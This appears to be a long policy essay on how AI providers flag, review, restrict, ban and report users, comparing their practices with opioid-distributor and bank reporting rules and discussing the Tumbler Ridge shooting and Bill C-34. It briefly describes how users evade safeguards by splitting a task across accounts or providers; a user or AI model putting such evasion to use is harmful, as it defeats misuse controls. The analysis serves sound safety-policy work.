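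Verifying everyone's identity would harm many honest users. If 2 percent of a provider's 10 million users had no suitable document or refused to provide one, 200,000 people would lose access, all to hinder the 1,000 misusers in the earlier example. The rest would have their names attached to conversations about their health and marriages. Determined groups would still get through, as the Tennessee ring did with false IDs and other smurfing groups did with real ones.

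Verified access is a narrower version that requires proof of identity and purpose only from people who want help with risky work, such as testing a company's defenses. If 1 percent of 10 million users want such help and 2 percent of them cannot or will not verify, 2,000 people lose access to that help but keep everything else. Knowing why a security tester asks about break-ins should also help the provider avoid some of the false alarms that affect such users most.

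However, verified access covers only requests that someone has classified as risky. The plumber's questions about bank transfers would never require it, and neither would most parts of a task split into harmless pieces. It works best when at least one essential part is dangerous and hard to find elsewhere. Programs that give verified users more freedom also attract impostors, which is presumably why security research programs appear on Anthropic's list.

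A provider could instead copy the banks and punish the splitting itself, by closing accounts opened to get around a limit or a ban. It would not have to prove what the task was for. But many people keep separate accounts for work and home, so the rule, like the structuring law, would need to apply only when the user split the activity to evade a control.

### Sharing between providers

Even if one provider linked all of a user's accounts, the user could still get three parts of a task from that provider and two from another. With a threshold of four, neither provider's checklist would flag the user.

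Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. These indicators can help another provider recognize the same group without reading its users' conversations. They are most useful against operations that reuse payment methods or infrastructure, and much less useful against one person who signs up normally at two companies.

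To catch that person, providers would have to pool information about what individual users had obtained. They could copy the opioid clearinghouse, in which an independent body combines the records and tells each company only the total. Tablets are easy to total, but AI companies would first have to agree on a list of components and on what counts as supplying one. They would also create a central register of people who might be planning something terrible, most of whom would be innocent. Privacy law limits what they could put in it, and a leak would be much worse than a leak of pharmacy orders.

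Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly closes a novelist's account and the others follow automatically, the novelist loses access to every major model. The settlement's rule for dropped pharmacies is a better starting point, because it requires other distributors to consider the warning but not to act on it. AI providers could add a duty to send a correction to everyone who received the warning if the user turns out to be innocent.

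## Reviewing a flagged account and choosing a response

A flag shows only that an account looks unusual, so someone has to find out why. Masters Pharmaceutical, an American drug distributor, investigated flagged orders so badly that it lost the right to sell controlled drugs. The court case left a detailed record of how its staff handled those orders.

Masters Pharmaceutical, a drug distributor, paid the DEA $500,000 in 2009 to settle charges over unreported orders and promised to build a system for finding suspicious ones. The DEA later concluded that the company's staff routinely failed to follow the system, and it revoked the company's registration. A federal appeals court upheld the revocation in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* in June 2017. Judge Pillard's opinion explained that a distributor must report an order of unusual size, frequency or pattern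 unless an investigation dispels the suspicion.

Masters' computer program compared a pharmacy's orders of each drug over 30 days with its highest monthly total in the previous six months, and held the latest order if the new total was higher. It also held orders that were unusually frequent or oddly timed. The threshold for the monthly total was low. If an honest pharmacy's monthly orders vary at random, any month has a 1 in 7 chance of being the highest of the last seven, so the program would hold an order for each drug nearly twice a year.

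Company rules required staff to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation, write it down and verify it independently. Staff also had to get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the most recent month, and compare the order with the pharmacy's whole file, including notes from any visits.

On hundreds of occasions, they neither did this nor reported the order. They deleted some orders and reduced others until the program no longer flagged them. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and nobody recorded the homes' names or asked how many residents they had. Another said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked whether those doctors would prescribe such strong painkillers. Staff justified some orders as within the pharmacy's limit, although the program had held them for exceeding it. They shipped others "with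 reservation" without telling DEA.

Shrinking a pharmacy's order may have kept some oxycodone off the market, but it also hid how much the pharmacy had tried to buy. An AI provider makes a similar mistake if it refuses a request and keeps no record of it.

According to Pillard, a distributor that chooses to investigate must record the customer's explanation so that it can verify it and see whether it changes. If the explanation conflicts with other information, the distributor must investigate further, and it must resolve every red flag that raised the suspicion. One of Masters' customers said that controlled drugs made up 30 percent of its prescriptions, but its own report showed nearly 70 percent.

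The case also depended on how much evidence a report requires. An administrative judge at DEA thought Masters needed to report an order only if the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs. The agency's head rejected this because a suspicion can rest on slight evidence. That standard is reasonable for sending a report to investigators but would be a poor one for closing an account.

A distributor can skip the investigation by reporting the order and refusing to ship it. This makes AmerisourceBergen's policy of canceling every flagged line safe for the company, though not for patients who need the medicine. Hull (2018), who had worked on Masters' brief, writes in *DEA Administrative Decisions* that the industry still complained that the reporting rules were unclear.

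### How OpenAI reviews an account

Under the process OpenAI described in April 2026, automated tools flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged material, the surrounding conversation, and any relevant pattern of behavior over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review.

A small number of cases that may involve serious real-world harm get an in-depth investigation. Investigators use structured criteria to assess the risk, and OpenAI may contact the police as a result. If OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

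These reviewers have one advantage over Masters' staff, because the conversation often contains the user's reasons. But they have nothing like a pharmacy's dispensing records to check those reasons against. The process OpenAI describes also has no step for asking the user to explain before a ban, so reviewers may not hear the user's side until the appeal.

Some providers cannot always look at the context. By default, Google does not have people review the prompts of cloud customers that have signed its Cloud Master Agreement, even when they use Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), one of its frontier models. For that model, Google instead analyzes patterns of use automatically.

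### Responses short of a ban

Providers have several options between ignoring a flag and closing an account. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers developers who use its Gemini models, the company first emails the developer to understand what they are doing. It may then limit usage, suspend access temporarily or, as a last resort, close the account. Closure can extend to other Google services, so a mistaken closure could cut someone off from much more than a model.

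As a middle step, Anthropic may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, then return them to normal after a period with few or no violations, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*. Anthropic also has a milder response to individual requests. According to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, the older Opus 4.8 answers in place of Claude Fable 5 when classifiers detect a cybersecurity request.

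OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company handles accounts that pass a risk threshold for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI may send such an account to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It may also act on requests that have both harmless and harmful uses if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation.

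OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious setting, which it says it applies to accounts it considers higher risk (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company also warns that its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where attackers and defenders need the same help. In its tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a security flaw with the standard safeguards, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, a program for approved defenders. An invitation to get verified may therefore be more useful to an honest security tester than a warning.

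A response can also affect people who did nothing unusual. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organization can temporarily lose access to certain models because of one user's suspicious activity. If the organization gives each user an identifier, OpenAI can cut off only that user, after a human review and warnings.

The earlier inequality compared suspension with doing nothing. To choose among these responses, a provider should compare each one with the next milder one. Let p be the chance that the user is a misuser. The stricter response is better only if:

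p > extra harm to an innocent user / (extra harm prevented + extra harm to an innocent user)

Suppose that banning a misuser prevents 100 units of harm, and banning an innocent user causes 100. The other numbers below are also invented:

| Response | Harm prevented if guilty | Harm caused if innocent | Chance of misuse needed | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | An odd pattern that an automated second look confirms |
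| Answer more cautiously | 50 | 1 | 2% | Several requests that point to the same kind of harm |
| Limit features | 70 | 5 | 17% | Repeated attempts after refusals or a warning |
| Suspend | 80 | 20 | 60% | Conversations that a reviewer has read and cannot explain as honest work |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 80% | Misuse that a reviewer has confirmed after checking the user's explanation |

Suspending an account prevents 10 more units of harm than limiting its features if the user is misusing it, but does 15 more units of harm if the user is innocent. Suspension is therefore the better choice only when the chance of misuse exceeds 15/25, or 60 percent. It is better than doing nothing once the chance exceeds 20 percent, so a provider that overlooked the milder options would suspend far too many people.

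These levels depend heavily on the harm at stake. If all the figures for harm prevented were a thousand times larger, as they might be for a biological weapon, the level for a ban would fall from 80 percent to about 0.4 percent.

### One account from flag to decision

Suppose a provider uses the levels in the table and flags the plumber's account in June. If only 1 flag in 480 is correct, as in the earlier example, the flag alone does not justify even asking a question.

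A second program then reads summaries of the account and finds the progression from invoices to a telephone script. If this progression is 20 times as common among flagged misusers as among flagged innocent users, the odds of misuse rise from 1:479 to 20:479, a chance of about 4 percent.

That is enough for the chatbot to ask for an explanation and answer more cautiously. It still helps with invoices and explains how telephone fraud works, but it clearly labels any letter it writes in a bank's style as fake. An honest speaker can still show the labeled letter to a retirement club, but a fraudster would have to remove the label and might as well write the letter without help.

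The plumber replies that the script is for talks at retirement clubs. A fraudster could give the same answer, though Masters' staff might have asked nothing further. If 90 percent of innocent users and 60 percent of fraudsters can give a plausible explanation, hearing one reduces the chance of misuse only to about 2.7 percent. The reviewer records the answer and asks for evidence that can be checked, such as a club's announcement of a talk.

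Suppose half of innocent users could provide this, but only 1 in 20 fraudsters could. If the reviewer confirms the talk with the club, the chance of fraud falls to about 0.3 percent and the provider can lift the restrictions. If the plumber has nothing to offer, the chance rises only to about 5 percent, because many honest people wouldn't have anything either. In that case, the provider continues to give cautious answers but leaves the account open.

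In July, the plumber pastes in 200 names and phone numbers and asks for a version of the script personalized for each person. If such a request is 50 times as common among fraudsters as among innocent users with the same history, the chance of misuse rises to about 73 percent. The provider can now suspend the account and ask the plumber about the list.

A ban would need more evidence, such as a second account on the same payment card that contains the script written in the names of three real banks. If the plumber cannot explain this either, the provider has good grounds to close both accounts.

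Real reviewers would not have such exact numbers, but they can ask how much more likely a fraudster is than an honest user to produce each new piece of evidence, and they can avoid counting the same suspicion twice.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Most users who face a ban never go through such a careful process. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would have required about 1,900 full-time reviewers, so software probably made most of these decisions with little or no human review.

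Anthropic also publishes the number of appeals and the number of bans it overturned:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

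The last column is not a false-alarm rate, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many innocent users Anthropic had.

Appeals are a poor guide to how many bans were wrong, because few users appeal. In the first half of 2026, there was about one appeal for every 29 bans. If every unappealed ban was correct, the only mistakes were the 42,000 bans Anthropic overturned, or 0.4 percent of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million mistakes. Even that range is uncertain, since Anthropic may have rejected some good appeals and accepted some bad ones.

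The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone who is banned. A reseller with thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, while a programmer who has lost a paid account has a strong one. An innocent person who had used Claude twice might switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

Many bans may also be unrelated to dangerous use. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service. The published totals combine all three, so they don't show how many bans were for dangerous use.

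The description of the figures has also changed. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mention only violations of its Usage Policy. The description published with the January 2026 figures adds violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Comparisons across that change are therefore unreliable, even if Anthropic was already banning people for those reasons.

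The latest rise is harder to dismiss, since the description stayed the same. Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, but overturned bans grew about 25-fold. Anthropic's automated bans may have become less accurate, Anthropic may have mistakenly banned a large group of users because of their location, or its reviewers may have become more generous. A breakdown by reason for the ban would help distinguish these explanations.

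Some users may also have appealed in June and received an answer in July, in which case the table understates the success rate among appeals that Anthropic had decided.

Reviewing only the appeals takes much less staff time than reviewing every ban. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would occupy about 66 people for six months. A provider without enough staff to read every account before closing it can still read the account of every user who appeals. This works only if users know they can appeal and have enough information to do so.

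### What to tell the user

Users will struggle to answer an accusation if they don't know what it is. OpenAI says its notices give the reason for a warning, suspension or closure and the next steps. A user who appeals a warning or closure should describe the relevant activity and explain why the decision was wrong. If a notice gave only a general reason, such as "repeated violations of our Usage Policy", the plumber would have to guess which conversations over several months had caused the problem.

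Providers also have good reasons to withhold some information. OpenAI omitted details from its description of Astra's safeguards because attackers might use them, much as drug distributors keep their thresholds secret. A fraudster who learns exactly what led to a ban can open another account and avoid that behavior.

A provider can reduce this conflict by describing the user's conduct without revealing the score, the threshold or the other signals it used to detect it. It could tell the plumber that the problem was a request in July to personalize a bank script for 200 people. The plumber already knows about that request, so a guilty plumber would learn little, and an innocent one could explain the list.

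It is harder to decide what to tell users whose accounts are linked. If the provider tells a user that it linked two accounts through a payment card, a fraudster will use a different card next time. The provider could instead tell the user that their account appears connected to another one that broke the rules, and ask whether anyone shares their card, device or network. A parent who pays for three children's accounts could then explain the connection.

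Hiding the response from the user is harder to defend. The software developer Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in Anthropic's June system card about requests for help developing frontier AI models. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective on such requests without telling the user. According to the change log in a later version of the card, Anthropic chose to switch these requests to an Opus model instead, as it does for its other safeguards.

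Hidden limits may delay an evader, who has to work out whether the model is failing or has been limited. But an innocent user may waste days on bad answers and won't know to appeal, so the provider loses an easy way to discover its false alarms. The same problem can arise when a provider makes a chatbot more cautious with one account and the user notices only that it refuses more often.

Appeals also need to be decided soon enough to help the user. OpenAI's temporary cybersecurity limits on business customers last seven days, and customers who need access sooner have to contact support. Anthropic warns that its replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. But it lets banned users log in to request their data, with some restrictions, which reduces the harm of a mistaken ban while they wait.

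Ideally, someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal. That person should see the user's explanation alongside the original conversations. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", though appeals are supposed to find mistakes. European privacy law may limit decisions that software makes alone.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets some users in the EU take a dispute to an outside body. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the law covers only some aspects of Claude.ai.

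The Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many cases in which an online platform did not supply the content the Centre needed to review. The Centre then decides in the user's favor by default, without examining what the user did. A reviewer of chatbot bans would have the same problem unless the provider handed over the conversations, and some innocent users might rather lose their accounts than let another stranger read them.

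## Deciding when to report a user to the authorities

Closing an account stops only what the user was doing with it. If the plumber has already phoned some of the 200 people on the list, closing the account doesn't help them, and the provider has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced the same decision in a much more serious case in June 2025, over an account whose owner killed eight people the following February.

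### The Tumbler Ridge account

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to make a referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police because, according to the letter, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

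On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then attacked the town's secondary school. She killed eight people in all, five of them students, and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to police figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and later Canadian reports. Newsday reported that police had dealt with her before over her mental health. A referral would therefore have concerned someone they already knew, but nobody can say what they would have done with it.

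OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for detecting banned users who return had not caught her.

O'Leary also described a change in the criteria for referrals. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The risk still has to be imminent and credible, but reviewers now recognize that a user may pose such a risk without ever mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

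She said the work with experts on the criteria took place "several months" before the letter. If OpenAI was already using the new criteria before the attack, it might have found the account by reviewing its old bans. A provider that loosens its criteria should therefore apply them to past cases as well as new ones. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

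The victims and their families describe the review differently. By early September 2026 they had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. They also allege that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about referrals (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)).

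No court has tested these allegations. Both sides agree that staff reviewed the account, that OpenAI banned it and that nobody told the police before the attack. They disagree about what the reviewers concluded, but their accounts may be compatible, since investigators could have thought the threat credible while the company decided that it was not imminent.

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argue that any case should be heard in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). That argument leaves open whether the company should have called the police.

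### What the law requires of other businesses

OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent, and would have broken no American one if the same thing had happened in the United States. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, explains that both countries let a company disclose a user's information in an emergency but do not require it to. Several other businesses have no such choice:

| Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Secrecy toward the customer | Legal protection for the reporter |
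|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug distributors (21 U.S.C. § 832) | Discovery of a suspicious order or series of orders | On discovery, with no set number of hours | None in the section | None in the section |
| Sellers of explosives precursors in the EU (Regulation 2019/1148, Article 9) | Reasonable grounds to suspect that a purchase is for making explosives | 24 hours after the seller decides it is suspicious | None in the article | None in the article |
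| US banks (Bank Secrecy Act) | A suspicious transaction, generally of $5,000 or more | 30 days after detection, or 60 if there is no suspect, with a phone call at once in urgent cases | The bank must not tell the customer | Protection from civil lawsuits |
| US online services (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material or related crimes | As soon as reasonably possible | None in the section | Limited liability, except for misconduct such as recklessness |

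The deadlines roughly follow how quickly the harm can happen. Investigators can trace laundered money months later, so a bank has time to look into a transaction before reporting it. A seller who has just sold someone the ingredients for a bomb cannot wait 30 days to report it. A duty to report threats of violence would need a deadline of hours, which leaves little time for the careful review that keeps innocent people out of police files.

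The triggers also require different kinds of judgment. A seller of explosives precursors considers whether the buyer seems unclear about the intended use, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying cash, all of which a clerk can notice in a few minutes. Under section 2258A, the material is usually the crime itself, so a reviewer can look at an image and decide, but a reviewer who reads a threat has to predict what a stranger will do.

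A bank can report a customer, leave the account open and say nothing. When an AI provider bans someone, the user learns that their behavior was noticed, and the provider can no longer see what they do next. A provider that intends to report a user should therefore do so before the ban or at the same time. Keeping the account open for longer would avoid alerting the user, but the provider might then be helping them plan an attack.

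Van Dort notes that Section 2258A punishes providers for failing to report what they know about but does not require them to look for anything. A company that searches its traffic carefully therefore takes on thousands of duties to report, nearly all of which it would avoid by never looking. If lawmakers copied this approach for threats of violence, they would give providers a reason to monitor less.

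### What happened to the reports

A report is useful only if somebody reads it. In September 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that DEA had been slow to respond to the growth of opioid abuse and had no way to upload all the suspicious order reports its field offices received. In January 2020, GAO found that field offices kept some of these reports on paper, and that investigators looking for information on a pharmacy had to search each office and each database separately.

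The reports were also hard to use. DEA had not decided what they should contain, so some did not give investigators enough to act on. Each distributor defined a suspicious order in its own way, which made reports from different firms difficult to compare. In October 2019, DEA opened an online system that requires a reason for each report, but at the time of GAO's audit, firms could still report by email, fax or telephone.

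The DEA counted the penalties it imposed, the inspections it completed and the community events it held, but did not measure whether its data reduced the amount of opioids reaching the illegal market. Distributors had been reporting for decades by then, and nobody could say how much the reports had helped.

Most of the people GAO interviewed in the industry saw little value in real-time reporting. A representative of pharmacists said that stopping a single order would rarely make much difference to public health, and that trends mattered more. Trends probably also matter more in many referrals from AI providers. Unless someone is in immediate danger, a detective would learn more from a summary of an account's activity over four months than from one alarming message.

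In December 2010, Norway's customs service gave the Police Security Service a list of people who had bought chemicals from a company in Poland. One of them was the man who killed 77 people on July 22, 2011, with a bomb in Oslo and a shooting at a youth camp. The security service had not investigated him before the attacks. In 2012, the government's 22 July Commission concluded that the service could have become aware of him in time if it had worked better and kept a broader focus, but found no grounds for saying that it could and should have prevented the attacks. His purchase was small, and nothing on the list suggested he was more dangerous than the others.

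### Child abuse reports

AI providers already file many reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that passes them to police forces around the world. OpenAI may include the material itself and information about the user and the victim.

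The number of users involved is probably smaller than the number of reports. In its report on the first half of 2025, OpenAI said it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total also counts supplements to earlier reports.

Police cannot use all the reports they get from NCMEC. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 in 2024 and classed 99,375, about 48 percent, as not criminal under German law. Irish police received 4,192 in 2020 and confirmed abuse material in 852, about one in five. These figures cover every online service, most of which are not chatbots. They also understate how often the companies were right, because an image may be illegal where the company is based but legal where the user lives.

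Even so, half of the German reports described a crime, but the checklist for harmful projects, run on a service with 10 million users, would be right about once in 480 flags. One reason for the difference is that software can recognize a known image by checking it against a database. Nobody can build such a database for threats, because the same sentence may come from a novelist, a bored teenager or someone who intends to carry it out.

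### Why businesses report too much

Suppose a law fined a provider $850,000 for every real threat it failed to report, and writing a report cost $100. A provider that thought only of its own money would report whenever

chance that the threat is real > cost of a report / fine

which is 100/850,000, or 1 in 8,500. It would send the police 8,499 harmless people for each dangerous one at that margin.

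The formula does not include the effects on people who are visited by the police after a report. It might include them indirectly if those people could sue the reporter, but a law that protects reporters from lawsuits removes that risk. Banks have this protection, and they also face penalties that already encourage them to over-report.

Section 2258A sets a maximum fine of $850,000 for a large provider's first knowing and willful failure to report. A provider that misjudged a hard case in good faith would owe nothing, so it has less reason to over-report. A duty to report threats could use the same standard and protect only reports that a trained person had reviewed. Providers would then have no reason to forward every flag to the police unread.

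### The duty to warn

On September 21, 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counted it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. The province wants to recover what it spent on policing, health care and counseling, and the cost of demolishing and replacing the school. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

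The first of the province's eight claims is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. It relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told his psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. The court held that when therapists determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must use reasonable care to protect the potential victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

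No court has applied this duty to an AI company, as Sharma points out, and the province has several difficulties to overcome.

Courts do not usually make people liable for failing to stop a stranger's crime. The court in *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. The province can argue that people confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, and that OpenAI employs trained staff to judge how dangerous users are. OpenAI can answer that it does not treat anyone, that its reviewers never meet the user, and that no profession has standards for predicting violence from a chat log.

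Another problem for the families is that the threat may not have had an identifiable target. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court rejected a duty to warn about a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. OpenAI could rely on that decision if the June 2025 conversations named nobody. The families' claim that its investigators saw a threat to "real people" may be meant to answer this objection, but only the chat logs can show whether anyone was identifiable.

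The province would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The campus police in *Tarasoff* released the man even though a psychologist who had treated him had warned them. In Tumbler Ridge, eight months passed between the ban and the attack.

Two of the other claims rest on OpenAI's own monitoring. The province argues that the company supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse, and that it publicly promised to detect and refer threats but did so carelessly. A provider that made no such promises and never reviewed accounts would be harder to sue on these grounds. *Tarasoff* partly avoids this problem because it also covers dangers that a therapist should have recognized but didn't. Extending it to AI companies might push them to monitor more.

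Reporting users could also do harm. Justice Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, argued that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or withhold what their therapist needed to know. Some people now tell chatbots about violent thoughts that they would not tell anyone else. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may stop, and the chatbot will then be unable to calm them down or suggest help.

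### Bill C-34

The Canadian government told OpenAI in February 2026 to improve its safety measures quickly or face legislation, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to* (2026). In June the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers chatbots as well as social media.

As introduced, Bill C-34 does not require companies to report users to the police. It would instead require chatbot companies above a certain size to publish a safety plan. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the plan must include the company's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about content that suggests a risk of death or serious injury, and statistics on the notifications it has made. A company that never notifies the police could apparently comply by publishing a plan that lists no criteria.

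The bill also requires a chatbot to interrupt any user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to commit suicide or self-harm. The company must direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The referral could help someone who is desperate or undecided, but a user who has made up their mind can close the window, and the crisis service won't learn about them.

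British Columbia's attorney general had asked for a duty to report to the police, and in June she called its absence one of the bill's shortfalls. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, told her that the government preferred guidelines on what companies should report (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September she also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thought these were unnecessary because the bill's new duties and existing offences would give police and prosecutors adequate tools (The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026)).

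The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of November 16 (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). As of December 5, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee expected to consider amendments in the new year. Members could still propose a duty to report. But the government has a majority, and most of the proposals described in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) concern age limits, the design of social media feeds and the definition of hate speech.

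### Europe and the United States

The European Union may already have the kind of duty that British Columbia wanted. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned when it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. This applies whether the crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The rule covers hosting services of any size, although Van Dort describes it as a rule for large platforms.

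It is unclear whether the article applies to chatbots. A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot company arguably fits this definition because it stores prompts, uploaded files and saved conversations that the user can return to. But people use a chatbot mainly for the answers, which the company's own model generates, so the storage may be incidental. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports under the Act, so they accept that it covers at least some of what they do.

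If Article 18 does apply, its threshold for reporting is much lower than OpenAI's. The company would have to report a suspicion even if the danger was not imminent. OpenAI's reviewers might well have had to report the June 2025 account if its owner had lived in France.

Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 require companies to report some safety information, but neither requires them to identify anyone to the police. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents by what happens to or through the model, such as a loss of control that injures someone, so one user's threats would not normally qualify. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots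 to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report how often they referred users to crisis services.

Van Dort proposes a federal tipline modeled on NCMEC. Providers would have to report content that their systems flagged as a serious threat, and experts would decide what to pass on to the police. This would spare companies the hardest decisions, and the experts would see cases from every provider, so they could learn which kinds of threat turn out to be real. But if providers had to send every flag, the tipline would receive the private conversations of a great many people who had done nothing wrong. Requiring human review first would reduce that number considerably.

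### How many referrals providers make

OpenAI publishes how many child abuse reports it makes, but not how many referrals it makes about violence. The best available figure comes second-hand from Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which cites a Wall Street Journal finding that the company typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. Some employees reportedly wanted to alert the police more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

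At that rate, OpenAI sends between 8,000 and 17,000 child abuse reports for every referral about violence. Part of the gap exists because the law requires OpenAI to report child abuse but lets it decide whether to report threats. The rest exists because illegal images are much easier to recognize than real threats. The Journal's figure may also come from before OpenAI loosened its criteria.

OpenAI publishes the number of emergency requests it receives from governments, in which the police approach the company rather than the company referring a user to the police. These requests rose from 10 in the second half of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI says it disclosed data in only one case in the earlier period.

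The statistics that Bill C-34 requires would fill part of this gap for Canada. To judge whether the criteria are good, outsiders would also need to know what the police did with each referral and whether they found a real danger. GAO criticized DEA for collecting reports for years without recording this kind of information.

### Three possible triggers

A provider or legislature could choose among three rules. The narrowest would require a report only when a threat is imminent, meaning that the user has described whom they will attack and when. A broader rule would require a report of any credible threat, even if the user had not stated a target or a time. The broadest would require a report of any suspicion that a reviewer could not rule out.

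Suppose reviewers at a large provider find 20,000 accounts a year with violent talk that they cannot dismiss, and 10 of those users will go on to attempt a serious attack. The remaining numbers are invented too:

| Trigger | Example of what it adds | Reports a year | Future attackers reported | Reports per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat | A user who names a former boss and says "Friday" | 30 | 2 | 15 |
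| Credible threat | A user who describes a grudge and a gun, and says that people will pay | 1,000 | 6 | 167 |
| Any suspicion | A user whose violent short stories all take place at one real school | 20,000 | 10 | 2,000 |

Lowering the reporting threshold from imminent threats to credible ones adds 970 reports and finds four more attackers, or about 240 reports per additional attacker. Lowering it again to any suspicion adds another 19,000 reports and finds four more, or 4,750 per additional attacker.

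The police may not be able to stop an attacker even after receiving a report. If they could prevent a quarter of the attacks they hear about, they would prevent one every two years under the imminent trigger and three every two years under the credible trigger. If each report takes five hours to check, the work would occupy two or three officers under the credible trigger and 50 if every suspicion were reported.

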